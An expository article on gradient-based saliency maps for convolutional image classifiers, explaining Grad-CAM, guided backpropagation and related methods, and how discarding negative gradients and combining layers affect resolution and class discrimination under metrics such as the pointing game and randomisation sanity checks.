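# Discarding Negative Gradients and Combining Layers in Saliency Maps: Resolution against Class Discrimination

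## How a class score becomes a heat map

A saliency map is a heat map over an input image that shows how much each part of the image matters to one output score of a neural network. An image classifier gives a photograph of a cat and a dog separate scores for "cat" and "dog", and a good saliency map for "cat" is bright on the cat and dark on the dog. People use these maps mainly to find out what a classifier relies on. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine, but it reached only 82% test accuracy. The network's saliency maps were bright on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, and the retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set.

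Many saliency methods use gradients, which measure how much a class score would change if a pixel or a value inside the network changed slightly. Two common operations make gradient maps look sharper. One discards negative gradient contributions, and the other, multi-layer aggregation, combines maps computed at several layers into one. Both may weaken class discrimination, which is the degree to which the map changes, and moves to the right object, when the user asks about another class.

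### The parts of a convolutional network

A convolutional network turns an image into class scores through a sequence of layers. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) described VGG-16, a plain design that saliency researchers have often used as a test case. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each convolutional layer slides small 3 by 3 filters over its input grid. At every position, a filter multiplies the values under it by its learned weights and adds the products. The result is large where the local pattern fits the weights. The grid of activations that one filter produces is called a channel. The first convolutional layers of VGG-16 have 64 channels, and the last have 512.

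A ReLU (rectified linear unit) follows each convolution and applies the function max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Activations after a ReLU are therefore never negative, but gradients can have either sign.

Five max-pooling layers, one after each block of convolutions, keep only the largest value in every 2-by-2 window and so halve the height and width of the grid. Three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, then produce 1,000 logits. A logit is the network's raw score for a class. The softmax function converts the logits $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

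$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{c'} \exp S_{c'}}$$

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, the other network that comes up often. It is built from blocks with shortcut connections that add a block's input to its output, and it shrinks its grid sooner than VGG-16 does. At the end, it averages each channel of the last grid to a single number (global average pooling) and computes the logits from those averages with one linear layer, rather than a stack of fully connected layers.

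For a 224-pixel image the grids have these sizes:

| Block of layers | VGG-16 grid | Spacing of cells in pixels | ResNet-50 grid | Spacing of cells in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 224 × 224 | 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 |
| Second | 112 × 112 | 2 | 56 × 56 | 4 |
| Third | 56 × 56 | 4 | 28 × 28 | 8 |
| Fourth | 28 × 28 | 8 | 14 × 14 | 16 |
| Fifth | 14 × 14 | 16 | 7 × 7 | 32 |

As the grid shrinks, the number of channels grows. He et al. doubled the number of filters whenever they halved the grid's height and width, which keeps the amount of computation per layer about constant. ResNet-50 ends with only 49 positions but 2,048 channels at each.

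Depth also widens the region of the image that a single activation depends on, called its receptive field. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) note in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that this region grows linearly with each added layer and multiplicatively with each subsampling step. Two stacked 3-by-3 convolutions cover 5 by 5 input positions and three cover 7 by 7, while pooling between layers multiplies the reach of the layers that follow. In the software library *receptive field*, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) list a receptive field of 483 pixels for the end of ResNet-50, more than twice the width of the image. A late activation can therefore in principle depend on the whole image, while an early one can respond to an edge or a patch of fur.

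Treating a bright cell in the last grid as information about the patch of image underneath it is a fair approximation, even if the cell's receptive field extends far beyond that patch. This is partly because pixels near the centre of the receptive field affect the cell much more, since many more paths through the network connect them to it. Luo and colleagues proved, for simplified networks, that the influence of pixels falls off from the centre roughly like a Gaussian bell curve. With n layers, the width of the bell grows only like √n, while the full receptive field grows like n.

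### The gradient at the pixels

The simplest gradient map goes all the way back to the image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a case where the answer is clear. If the score of class c were a linear function of the image, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, the size of each weight would tell how much its pixel matters. A real network is far from linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the logit:

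$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max_{\text{colour}} |w_{ij,\text{colour}}|$$

Backpropagation computes these derivatives in a single pass. It starts with a 1 at the chosen logit and a 0 at all others, then applies the chain rule layer by layer back to the image. A ReLU passes the gradient unchanged where its activation was positive in the forward pass and sets it to zero elsewhere. Each pixel ends up with three derivatives, one per colour channel, and the map uses the one with the largest absolute value.

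Saliency methods usually start from the logit rather than the softmax probability. In the same paper, Simonyan and colleagues generated images that maximise a class score, and they avoided the probability because it can also rise when the scores of *other* classes fall. They also tried maximising the probability, but the images were less striking.

This map has the finest possible resolution, with one value for each of the 50,176 pixels. It leaves out the signs of the derivatives, so a pixel whose brightening would lower the "cat" score ranks as high as one whose brightening would raise it by the same amount. This is easy to defend for pixels, because a negative derivative on a black cat's back may only mean that an even blacker back would raise the score, which is hardly evidence against a cat. The sign has a more definite meaning inside the network, where an activation after a ReLU measures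 how strongly some pattern is present, from zero upwards. A negative derivative there means that more of the pattern lowers the class score.

### CAM and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM) reads the map off a late layer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, devised it for networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer, as ResNet-50 does. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel k at row i and column j, Z for the number of positions in the grid, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that connects the average of channel k to the logit of class c. Apart from a constant bias term, the logit is

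$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \Big( \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} \Big)$$

The second form only swaps the order of the sums. The bracketed term is the class activation map $M_c(i,j)$, and its average over all positions is the logit. (Zhou and colleagues wrote the pooling as a sum, which changes only the constant.) CAM thus divides the score exactly among the positions in the image. Some weights are negative, so some cells are negative too and subtract from the score. If you delete those cells, the map's average no longer equals the logit.

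CAM's drawback is that it works only with certain architectures. To apply it to VGG-16, Zhou and colleagues had to replace the fully connected layers with a convolutional layer followed by pooling, then fine-tune the network. The share of images for which the top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4%.

Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, removes this restriction by taking the channel weights from gradients. Write $y^c$ for the logit of class c. The method has two steps:

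$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The derivative $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ measures how much the logit would change if channel k were slightly more active at one position. Averaging it over all positions gives the channel's weight $\alpha^c_k$, which is positive if more activity in the channel would raise the logit on average and negative if it would lower it. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 512 such weights, each the mean of 196 derivatives. The method then multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the results at each position, including the negative ones, and sets any negative sums to zero.

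On a network with global average pooling, the derivative at every position is $w^c_k / Z$, so the Grad-CAM weight equals the CAM weight up to a constant factor. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore call Grad-CAM a strict generalisation of CAM. However, they also added a final ReLU, which removes the negative cells that CAM keeps, because those cells probably belong to other classes. The ReLU greatly improves localisation, the agreement between the highlighted region and the annotated position of the object. Without it, the share of ImageNet pictures for which the first guess at class and box was wrong rose from 59.65% to 74.98%.

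### Why enlarging a map adds nothing to it

A Grad-CAM map is a 14 by 14 grid of numbers for VGG-16 and a 7 by 7 grid for ResNet-50. To lay it over the photograph, software enlarges it to 224 by 224 pixels, usually by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of at most the four nearest cells. The weights depend only on the pixel's position, so 49 numbers determine all 50,176 values of the enlarged ResNet-50 map. The soft contours that seem to follow a dog's back come from the interpolation. Because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value in it, the brightest point is always at the centre of a cell or at the pixel next to it.

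Resolution therefore means the fineness of the grid *before* enlargement. A coarse grid can lose thin objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues used their maps to train a segmentation network, bicycles were missing from the result, and they suspected that the 14-by-14 grid was the cause. Zhou and colleagues removed the final layers of GoogLeNet, another classifier of the period, which changed its last grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14. The localisation error with five guesses fell from 49.34% to 43.00%, even though the altered network was a slightly worse classifier. One would expect a finer grid to help, but the comparison is not quite clean because the altered network also gained a new convolutional layer.

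### Where the sign can disappear

Suppose a layer has just two channels. One responds to fur and has weight +2 for the class "cat". The other responds to dog muzzles and has weight −3. In a cell on the cat, the fur channel has activation 2 and the muzzle channel 0. In a cell on the dog both have activation 2. (The numbers are invented for the illustration.)

| Rule for the "cat" map | Cell on the cat | Cell on the dog |
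|---|---|---|
| Signed sum, then ReLU, as in Grad-CAM | 4 | −2, shown as 0 |
| Negative weights set to zero, then sum | 4 | 4 |
| Absolute values of weights, then sum | 4 | 10 |

Grad-CAM locates the cat correctly because the muzzle channel's negative contribution cancels the fur channel's positive one on the dog before the final ReLU. The ReLU then only zeroes the cells where the sum is negative. People sometimes say that this ReLU makes Grad-CAM ignore negative evidence, which is misleading.

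The other two rows show how zeroing and taking absolute values differ, though both remove the sign. Zeroing ignores a channel that counts against the class, which here makes the map equally bright on both animals. Taking absolute values counts that channel in favor of the class, so the brightest cell of the "cat" map here is on the dog.

The signed sum can also darken a cell that contains part of the cat. If the cat's flank and the dog's muzzle fall in the same cell, which is plausible when a cell is 32 pixels wide, the sum is again −2.

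In a real method, negative values can drop out at four different steps:

- In the backward pass, at every ReLU on the way from the logit down. The true gradient passes where the forward activation was positive. The deconvolutional network, an older visualisation technique that Simonyan and colleagues compared with their own, instead passes the signal where the signal itself is positive, and guided backpropagation demands both. Suppression of this kind, repeated at each layer, is positive propagation.
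- On the gradients at one layer, before averaging turns them into channel weights. If a channel has derivative +3 at one position and −3 at another, its ordinary average is 0 and the channel plays no part in the map; with the negative zeroed first, the average is 1.5. Grad-CAM++, a later variant of Grad-CAM, zeroes gradients at this point.
- On each product of gradient and activation, before the channels come together. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, do this in a method named selective NormGrad. At each position they multiply gradient and activation channel by channel, set the negative products to zero, and take the length of the resulting vector as the value of the map.
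- On the finished map, after the sum over channels, as in Grad-CAM's final ReLU.

Positive aggregation sets negative gradients or products to zero, or takes their absolute values, before summing over channels. The final ReLU is not positive aggregation because it is applied after the sum.

The difference between clipping negative gradients and clipping negative products of gradient and activation depends on the network. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a product is negative only where the gradient is, and at a single position clipping either one gives the same result. The results differ in Grad-CAM because it averages the gradients over positions before multiplying them by the activations. In VGG-16, the fully connected layers give each position its own gradient, and the average mixes them. In ResNet-50's last layer, the gradient is the same at every position, as Rebuffi and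 colleagues note for all networks with global average pooling. Zeroing negative gradients there deletes every channel with a negative class weight, whether it is done before or after averaging. A result on one of these networks may therefore not hold on the other.

This method has led to two disputes. The first is whether to discard negative gradients, which may be noise that obscures an otherwise clear map or may be what separates the cat from the dog. The second is whether to add maps from earlier layers to the map from the last convolutional layer. The last layer has the features closest to the classes but the coarsest grid. Earlier layers have finer grids, but many classes share their features, and Grad-CAM deteriorates when applied to them. The two sides disagree about whether adding the earlier maps brings detail about the class or only about the image.

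## How sharpness, class specificity and localisation are measured

Looking at the maps is not enough to settle either dispute. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared the output of several saliency methods with that of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without a neural network, and some of the pictures were strikingly similar. Researchers therefore score maps with numbers, but the scores are not fully interchangeable. Pure noise gets a perfect result on some of them, and a map that ignores the class can do well on others.

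### Landing on the object

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, devised the pointing game. For every object class present in an image, the experimenter computes a map and finds its highest point. A point on any object of that class is a hit, and any other point is a miss. The accuracy for one class is

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{\#\text{hits}}{\#\text{hits} + \#\text{misses}}$$

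and the overall score is the mean over classes. The experimenter supplies the class, so it doesn't matter whether the network would have recognised the object. Zhang and colleagues used the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, which have boxes around the objects, and about 40,000 images from COCO, which has outlines for 80 categories.

They also counted a point as a hit if it fell within 15 pixels of the annotated region, to be fair to CAM, whose maps were only 7 cells across on the shorter side. With that side scaled to 224 pixels, each cell is 32 pixels wide, so a peak at the centre of a cell can be about 16 pixels from the spot that caused it, horizontally or vertically. The tolerance covers almost all of this error and also removes most of the advantage that a finer grid might have had.

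Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, which makes the pointing game easier. Always pointing at the centre scores 69.6% on VOC 2007, according to Rebuffi and colleagues, so a method that scores 75% is only slightly better than this baseline. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report results on a "difficult" subset, where objects of the target class cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. Pointing at the centre scores 42.4% on this subset. On COCO, it scores 27.7% on all images and 19.4% on the difficult ones.

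A miss in the pointing game can come from the map or from the network. In one of Zhang and colleagues' failure cases, the map for "sink" peaked on the faucet because the two often appear together. If the network recognises sinks by their faucets, the map is correct, but the pointing game still counts a miss.

The pointing game uses a single pixel of each map. Overlap measures use the whole shape: they keep the pixels above some threshold and compare that region with the annotated box or mask. The usual score is intersection over union, the area that the two regions share divided by the area that they cover together. The threshold matters a great deal. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018), in *Grad-CAM++*, compared their method with Grad-CAM on VOC 2012 at three thresholds:

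| Threshold | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Overlap, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

At the lowest threshold the two methods are nearly tied. Chattopadhyay and colleagues themselves note that Grad-CAM's maps have lower values in general, which explains at least part of the lead at higher thresholds. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning the threshold separately for each method on held-out images.

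Pointing and overlap scores can rank the same two methods in opposite order. Excitation backpropagation, the method of Zhang and colleagues, sends only positive signals down through the network. Its contrastive version subtracts the signal for "not this class" at the top layer. On the difficult VOC images, the contrastive version raised pointing accuracy with GoogLeNet from 60.4% to 72.3%. But it also raised the error from 38.7% to 57.0% when the task was to draw a box around the main object in ImageNet pictures. This is probably because subtraction leaves only the parts that distinguish the class, such as an elephant's head, which don't fill a box around the whole animal. Overlap scores tend to be higher for maps that cover the whole object, even if the class score depends on only a small part of it.

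The grid pointing game removes some of these ambiguities by building its own test images. The experimenter tiles images of different classes into a grid, say two by two, and computes a map for each of the classes. With $A^+_p$ for the positive part of the attribution at pixel p, the score for the class in cell i is

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell } i} A^+_p}{\sum_{p} A^+_p}$$

If a method draws the same map for all four classes, its average score is exactly 25% because the four shares add up to 1, however well the map outlines the objects. This is an advantage over the ordinary pointing game, where the score of such a map depends on how the objects are arranged in the image.

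The drawback is that the network has to process collages, which look unlike its training images. The score also doesn't measure detail finer than a cell, so a map that fills the right cell evenly, background included, gets 100%. Negative attribution doesn't affect the score either, so a map that marks the dog as strong evidence against "cat" scores the same as one that leaves the dog blank.

### Asking about a different class

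Max-min class correlation tests class discrimination without annotations. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, Rebuffi and colleagues computed one map for the highest-scoring class and another for the lowest-scoring class. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the two maps order the pixels and ranges from −1 to 1. Guided backpropagation and excitation backpropagation had correlations close to 1 at every layer of VGG-16, so their maps hardly depend on the class. Contrastive excitation backpropagation had the correlation closest to 0.

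Methods that sum signed values over channels, such as Grad-CAM, produced negative correlations between the maps for two classes. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to features that count for one class and against the other. They treat correlations near zero as ideal, but a strongly negative correlation hardly suggests class-blindness, since the map reverses because the class has changed. Noise, by contrast, gives a correlation near zero despite containing no information about the image.

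A high correlation between the maps for two classes isn't always an error if the maps are unsigned. Zhang and colleagues note that a map of gradient magnitudes is identical for "elephant" and for an artificial "not elephant" output with all the weights negated, since only the signs of the gradients differ. In one of Rebuffi and colleagues' examples, the highest-scored class is a corgi and the lowest is a black widow spider. The dog's face may well lower the spider's score, in which case an unsigned map should be bright on the face for both classes. Such a map correctly shows which regions affect the score, but it can't show which of them are evidence for the class.

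The lowest-scored class is also almost never in the picture, so telling it apart from a class that is, such as a spider from a corgi, is a much easier test than telling apart two classes that are both present, such as a cat and the dog beside it.

The restricted pointing game in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab, 2020) is closer to the cat-and-dog case. It uses only images with several object classes. Instead of computing a map for each class, as in the original game, it computes one map for the highest-scored class and compares that map's peak with the mask of every object class in the image.

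The gap between the two scores is easiest to read for images with exactly two classes. Let a be the rate at which the top class's map hits its own object, b the rate at which the second class's map hits its own object, and c the rate at which the top class's map hits the second object. Then

$$\text{original} = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad \text{restricted} = \frac{a+c}{2}, \qquad \text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{2}$$

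The gap is therefore half the difference between how often the second object's own map points to it and how often the wrong map does, so it can't exceed 50 percentage points here. In Khakzar and colleagues' tests on VGG-16, Grad-CAM fell from 74.1% to 48.9%, while guided backpropagation fell only from 48.7% to 47.5%.

A large gap is good evidence of class discrimination. A small gap is ambiguous, because a map that never finds any object doesn't have a gap either. Three invented methods show how the scores differ. Assume that the image contains two objects that do not overlap, each covering a fifth of the area:

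| Score | Peak always on the right object | Same outline of both objects for every class | New random noise for every class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pointing game | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| Restricted pointing game | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Max-min class correlation | low or negative | 1 | 0 |
| Grid pointing game, 2 × 2 | up to 100% | 25% | 25% |

The restricted game and the correlation are best used together. When there is no gap, a correlation near 1 means the map is class-blind, and one near 0 probably means it is noise. Correlations from different papers are not directly comparable. Khakzar and colleagues calculated theirs on VOC 2007 from histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the direction of edges in each patch, whereas Rebuffi and colleagues correlated the maps themselves.

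A looser variant compares the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen logit. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, did this on 200 images with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps A and B patch by patch:

$$\text{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{c_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{c_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\cdot\frac{c_2 + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{c_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

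Here m is the mean of a patch, v its variance, cov(A, B) the covariance of the two patches, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. Identical maps score 1. One group of methods scored very close to 1, so these are clearly insensitive to the class. The rest scored between 0.4 and 0.8. A score such as 0.6 is harder to interpret, because there is no obvious value for a good method.

Sixt and colleagues also introduced cosine similarity convergence, which traces where in the network the class information gets lost. They replace the backward signal at layer k with a vector of random numbers $v_1$, send it down by the method's own rule, and do the same with a second random vector $v_2$. At each lower layer l they compare the two results:

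$$s_{\cos} = \frac{r_l(v_1)^T\, r_l(v_2)}{\lVert r_l(v_1)\rVert\,\lVert r_l(v_2)\rVert}$$

If the value is 1 for all pairs, everything above layer k can change only the length or sign of the signal at layer l, not its pattern. For a linear rule, the layers between k and l then act like a rank-one matrix $c\gamma^T$, which turns any vector v into a multiple of c. Most of the modified backpropagation rules in the study reached at least 0.99. The measure applies only to methods that send a signal backwards through the layers.

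In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues calculate the similarity separately at each position. Two signals can therefore match perfectly at every position and still differ in which positions are strong. Contrastive excitation backpropagation seems to be an example. Sixt and colleagues found that it does not fix the convergence, yet it has the best class correlation in Rebuffi and colleagues' comparison and the best pointing accuracy in Zhang and colleagues'. The class apparently can still affect which area is highlighted, even when it has no influence on the fine pattern inside that area.

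### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed the parameter randomisation test, which checks whether a saliency map changes when random numbers replace the network's learned weights. The map should change if it explains what the network has learned. In the cascading version, they randomise the last layer first, then the last two, and so on down to the input. In the independent version, they randomise one layer at a time and keep the learned weights in the others. After each step, they compare the new map with the original by rank correlation, SSIM or the correlation of HOG features.

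Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers were randomised, but guided backpropagation maps did not change in any network or dataset, no matter how many layers were random. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them with over 95% accuracy. On images of handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of the digit. The researchers concluded that the method is unsuitable for debugging a model.

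Sixt and colleagues found that this result was wrong in one detail, because a bug in the code had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were randomised. They reproduced the main finding in their own run, where the maps on VGG-16 stayed identical when they randomised only the last layer. This first step of the cascade is the most informative for class discrimination. The last layer holds the weights that turn shared features into a particular logit, so randomising it is much like computing the map for an arbitrary class.

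For some methods, the outcome depends on whether the experimenter keeps the signs of the map's values. Adebayo and colleagues also tested gradient times input and integrated gradients, which averages gradients over a series of images that fade in from a blank one. When they took absolute values, the rank correlation with the original map stayed high, but when they kept the signs, it dropped to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. The outline of a bird stayed visible throughout, but the signs inside it were scrambled.

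Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two objections to using the test for ranking methods. One follows from the formula for SSIM. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of zero, so the second factor shrinks to $c_2/(c_2 + v_A + v_B)$, which is close to zero and therefore a nearly perfect result on this test. Plain gradients of deep ReLU networks are very noisy, which may explain part of their good score.

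The other objection is that randomising from the top leaves the early layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, whether trained or random. A faithful map should therefore be dark on the lake before and after randomisation, and the two maps should look somewhat alike. Binder and colleagues demonstrated this on VGG-16, where lake, grass and bare skin remained irrelevant after they randomised everything above the twelfth layer. In ResNet-34, shortcut connections carry much of the signal around any single layer, and the logits before and after randomising one layer were still clearly correlated.

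Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the earlier sanity-check results to the images used. A typical ImageNet photo has one centred object, which even a random network may highlight, so a correct map and a random one can look the same. They designed tasks in which this can't happen. In one, each image combined two pictures from different groups of classes, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and only the picture from the first group determined the label. An untrained network produced maps that were bright on both pictures. After training, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation were bright only on the espresso. Both methods pass this version of the test, but Yona and Greenfeld suspect that it may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

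These objections count against using the test to rank saliency methods. They do much less to show that guided backpropagation distinguishes between classes. Binder and colleagues explain why two maps should stay similar, but not why they should be identical. Yona and Greenfeld compare maps from different networks, but never compare one network's maps for two classes. A network trained to ignore baboons may have few features left that respond to them, in which case even a class-blind map would be dark on the baboon.

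Later researchers have adjusted the test. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, list adjustments that include changing how maps are preprocessed, paying attention to the choice of task, and sampling to reduce the effect of noise. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the way the random weights are drawn also makes a difference. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the original procedure, applying it to a vision transformer, and finds more similarity between maps with Pearson's correlation than with rank correlation. A pass is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which similarity measure was used and how the signs were handled.

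### Showing the network only the highlighted part

Confidence tests use the network itself as the judge. Chattopadhyay and colleagues multiply the image by its saliency map, so that dark areas of the map black out the image, and feed the result back in. Let $Y_i$ be the network's confidence in the class for the full image i and $O_i$ its confidence for the masked image. Over N images,

$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,Y_i-O_i)}{Y_i}, \qquad \text{increase in confidence} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[O_i>Y_i]$$

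The first should be low. The second, the percentage of images on which masking made the network more confident, should be high.

A map that is white everywhere leaves the image untouched and gets a perfect average drop of 0%. A map that highlights every salient object does almost as well. For example, a two-class network might give a photo of a cat and a dog a logit of 5 for each class, so that both probabilities are 0.5. A map that highlights both animals keeps the probability of "cat" at 0.5. A map that highlights only the cat hides the dog, and if the dog logit then falls to 1, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.98. The average drop is zero in both cases because the formula counts gains as zero. Only the increase in confidence distinguishes the class-specific map from the one that highlights both animals.

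The published numbers are consistent with this reasoning but don't prove it. On ImageNet, where most pictures show one main object, Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM on both average drop (36.84% against 46.56%) and increase (17.05% against 13.42%). On VOC 2007, where several classes often share an image, Grad-CAM++ still had the lower drop (19.53% against 28.54%), but Grad-CAM had more increases (21.43% against 18.96%). One would expect this if the Grad-CAM++ maps covered more of the image, including other objects. Brightness also affects the scores, since multiplying an image by a dim map darkens even the right object.

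Insertion and deletion avoid the brightness problem because they use only the order of the pixels. Deletion removes pixels from most to least salient and tracks the class probability. The score is the area under the curve, and a small area is good because it means the probability fell early. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. If a photo contains only a dog, a class-blind order that starts with the most conspicuous object is nearly the same as the best order for "dog", so neither test can distinguish them. Sixt and colleagues suggest that the insensitivity of many methods went unnoticed for so long partly because the standard datasets show a single object class per image.

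Guided backpropagation can do well on one test and badly on another. When Binder and colleagues covered image regions with patches from a blurred copy, in order of saliency, it clearly outperformed plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. But it does badly on randomisation tests, and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, concludes that good scores elsewhere do not make it useful for understanding a model. Both results can be correct if, as Zheng and colleagues propose, maps of this kind represent the information in the image that the network uses, rather than a score for each part of the input. Hiding that information would hurt the prediction whatever the class, so a high occlusion score is no evidence that the map is specific to that class.

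Half-covered images also look unlike anything in the training data, so the network may respond to the covering itself. The ROAR test addresses this by retraining the network from scratch on the altered images. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and the test isn't much help in measuring class specificity. Sixt and colleagues point out that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse on it than a random baseline, although by their analysis only guided backpropagation is insensitive to class.

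### What about resolution?

None of these scores measures resolution directly. The number of cells in a map is known in advance, but it only limits how much detail the map can carry about the network. An edge detector's output, for example, has a value for every pixel but contains no information about the network. Khakzar and colleagues make the same point about some maps from early layers, which they argue are not "high resolution" because they no longer explain the prediction at all.

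The pointing game is particularly insensitive to fine detail. Zhang and colleagues blurred the pixel-level gradient maps before scoring them, and this slightly improved the results. With GoogLeNet on the difficult VOC images, maps from a layer 14 cells across scored about the same as maps from one 56 cells across. For their contrastive method, only the 7-cell layer did slightly worse. A sharper map may therefore score higher for reasons unrelated to its sharpness.

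Overlap with exact object outlines comes closer to measuring sharpness, since a coarse map can't follow the frame of a bicycle. But these outlines are mostly edges in the image, which a method can pick up without using the class score.

A more direct check would be to average a fine map over blocks of 32 pixels, enlarge it again and repeat the tests. If the scores stay the same, the extra detail did not measurably affect them. One could also subtract the coarse version from the fine one and compare the remaining detail for "cat" and for "dog". Detail that is the same for both classes comes from the image, so only detail that differs between them can be about the class. Cosine similarity convergence is the nearest existing measure, because it compares the signals position by position and so ignores differences in which area is bright.

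## The case for discarding negative gradients

People who discard negative gradients reason that a unit (one channel at one position) that lowers the class score must be responding to something other than the chosen class, perhaps another animal or the background, so it doesn't belong on a map of the evidence for that class. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, describe the intuition that if a user wants to locate the dog in an image that also shows a cat, negative gradients should come from the area that shows the cat.

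The argument depends on what the map is for. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, illustrate this with a score that depends on four units:

$$f = a_1 + 10a_2 - 100a_3 + 1000a_4 + b$$

If the activations are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the units contribute 3, 20, −100 and 0 to the score. Unit $a_1$ has the largest activation. Unit $a_4$ has the largest gradient but contributes nothing because it is inactive. Unit $a_3$ has the largest contribution regardless of sign. Kim and colleagues prefer to rank units by signed contribution, which puts $a_2$ first and $a_3$ last. They argue that a classifier picks the class with the highest logit, so the important units are those that raise the logit most. This definition is sensible for finding what supports the class, but explaining why the score is so low requires $a_3$, which changes the score more than the other three units combined.

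The step from units to places in the image is less well justified. In the earlier example with fur and muzzle channels, deleting the muzzle channel from the "cat" map left the dog as bright as the cat, because the dog has fur too.

### Positive propagation at the ReLUs

The practice began with a technique for a different purpose, finding which pattern in an image had caused a particular activation in the middle of a network. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used a deconvolutional network (DeconvNet), which keeps that activation, sets all others in the layer to zero and runs the network's operations in reverse. Unpooling returns each value to the position of the maximum in the forward pass, which the method has stored in "switches". A ReLU then zeroes the negative values, and a convolution with flipped copies of the learned filters carries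 the result down one layer. These steps repeat until the signal reaches the pixels. In one case, a channel in the fifth layer responded strongly to image patches that seemed to have little in common, and the reconstructions showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

Zeiler and Fergus used the ReLU to keep the reconstructed activations positive, because the network's own activations are never negative. They didn't appeal to competing classes, and the argument about evidence for and against a class came later.

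Apart from the ReLU, DeconvNet computes an ordinary gradient. Simonyan and colleagues showed that backpropagation through a convolutional layer is also a convolution with the flipped filter. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, add that backpropagation through max-pooling sends the gradient to the same positions as the switches do. The methods therefore differ only in their ReLU rule, and one notation covers them all. Let x be the value that enters a ReLU in the forward pass, a = max(x, 0) the activation that leaves it, and R the signal that arrives from the layer above in the backward pass. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The last column applies each rule to four units with forward inputs x = (2, −1, 3, −2) and incoming signals R = (−1, 4, 5, −3):

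| Rule | Signal passed down | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $\mathbb{1}[x>0]\,R$ | (−1, 0, 5, 0) |
| DeconvNet | $\mathbb{1}[R>0]\,R$ | (0, 4, 5, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | $\mathbb{1}[x>0]\,\mathbb{1}[R>0]\,R$ | (0, 0, 5, 0) |
| RectGrad | $\mathbb{1}[aR>\tau]\,R$ | (0, 0, 5, 0) if 0 ≤ τ < 15 |

The first unit was active but lowers the score, so only the plain gradient passes its signal. The second was inactive, so a small change in its input would not affect the score. DeconvNet still passes its signal of 4 because it ignores the forward pass at this step. The third was active and raises the score, so every rule passes its signal. The fourth was inactive and its signal is negative, so no rule passes it.

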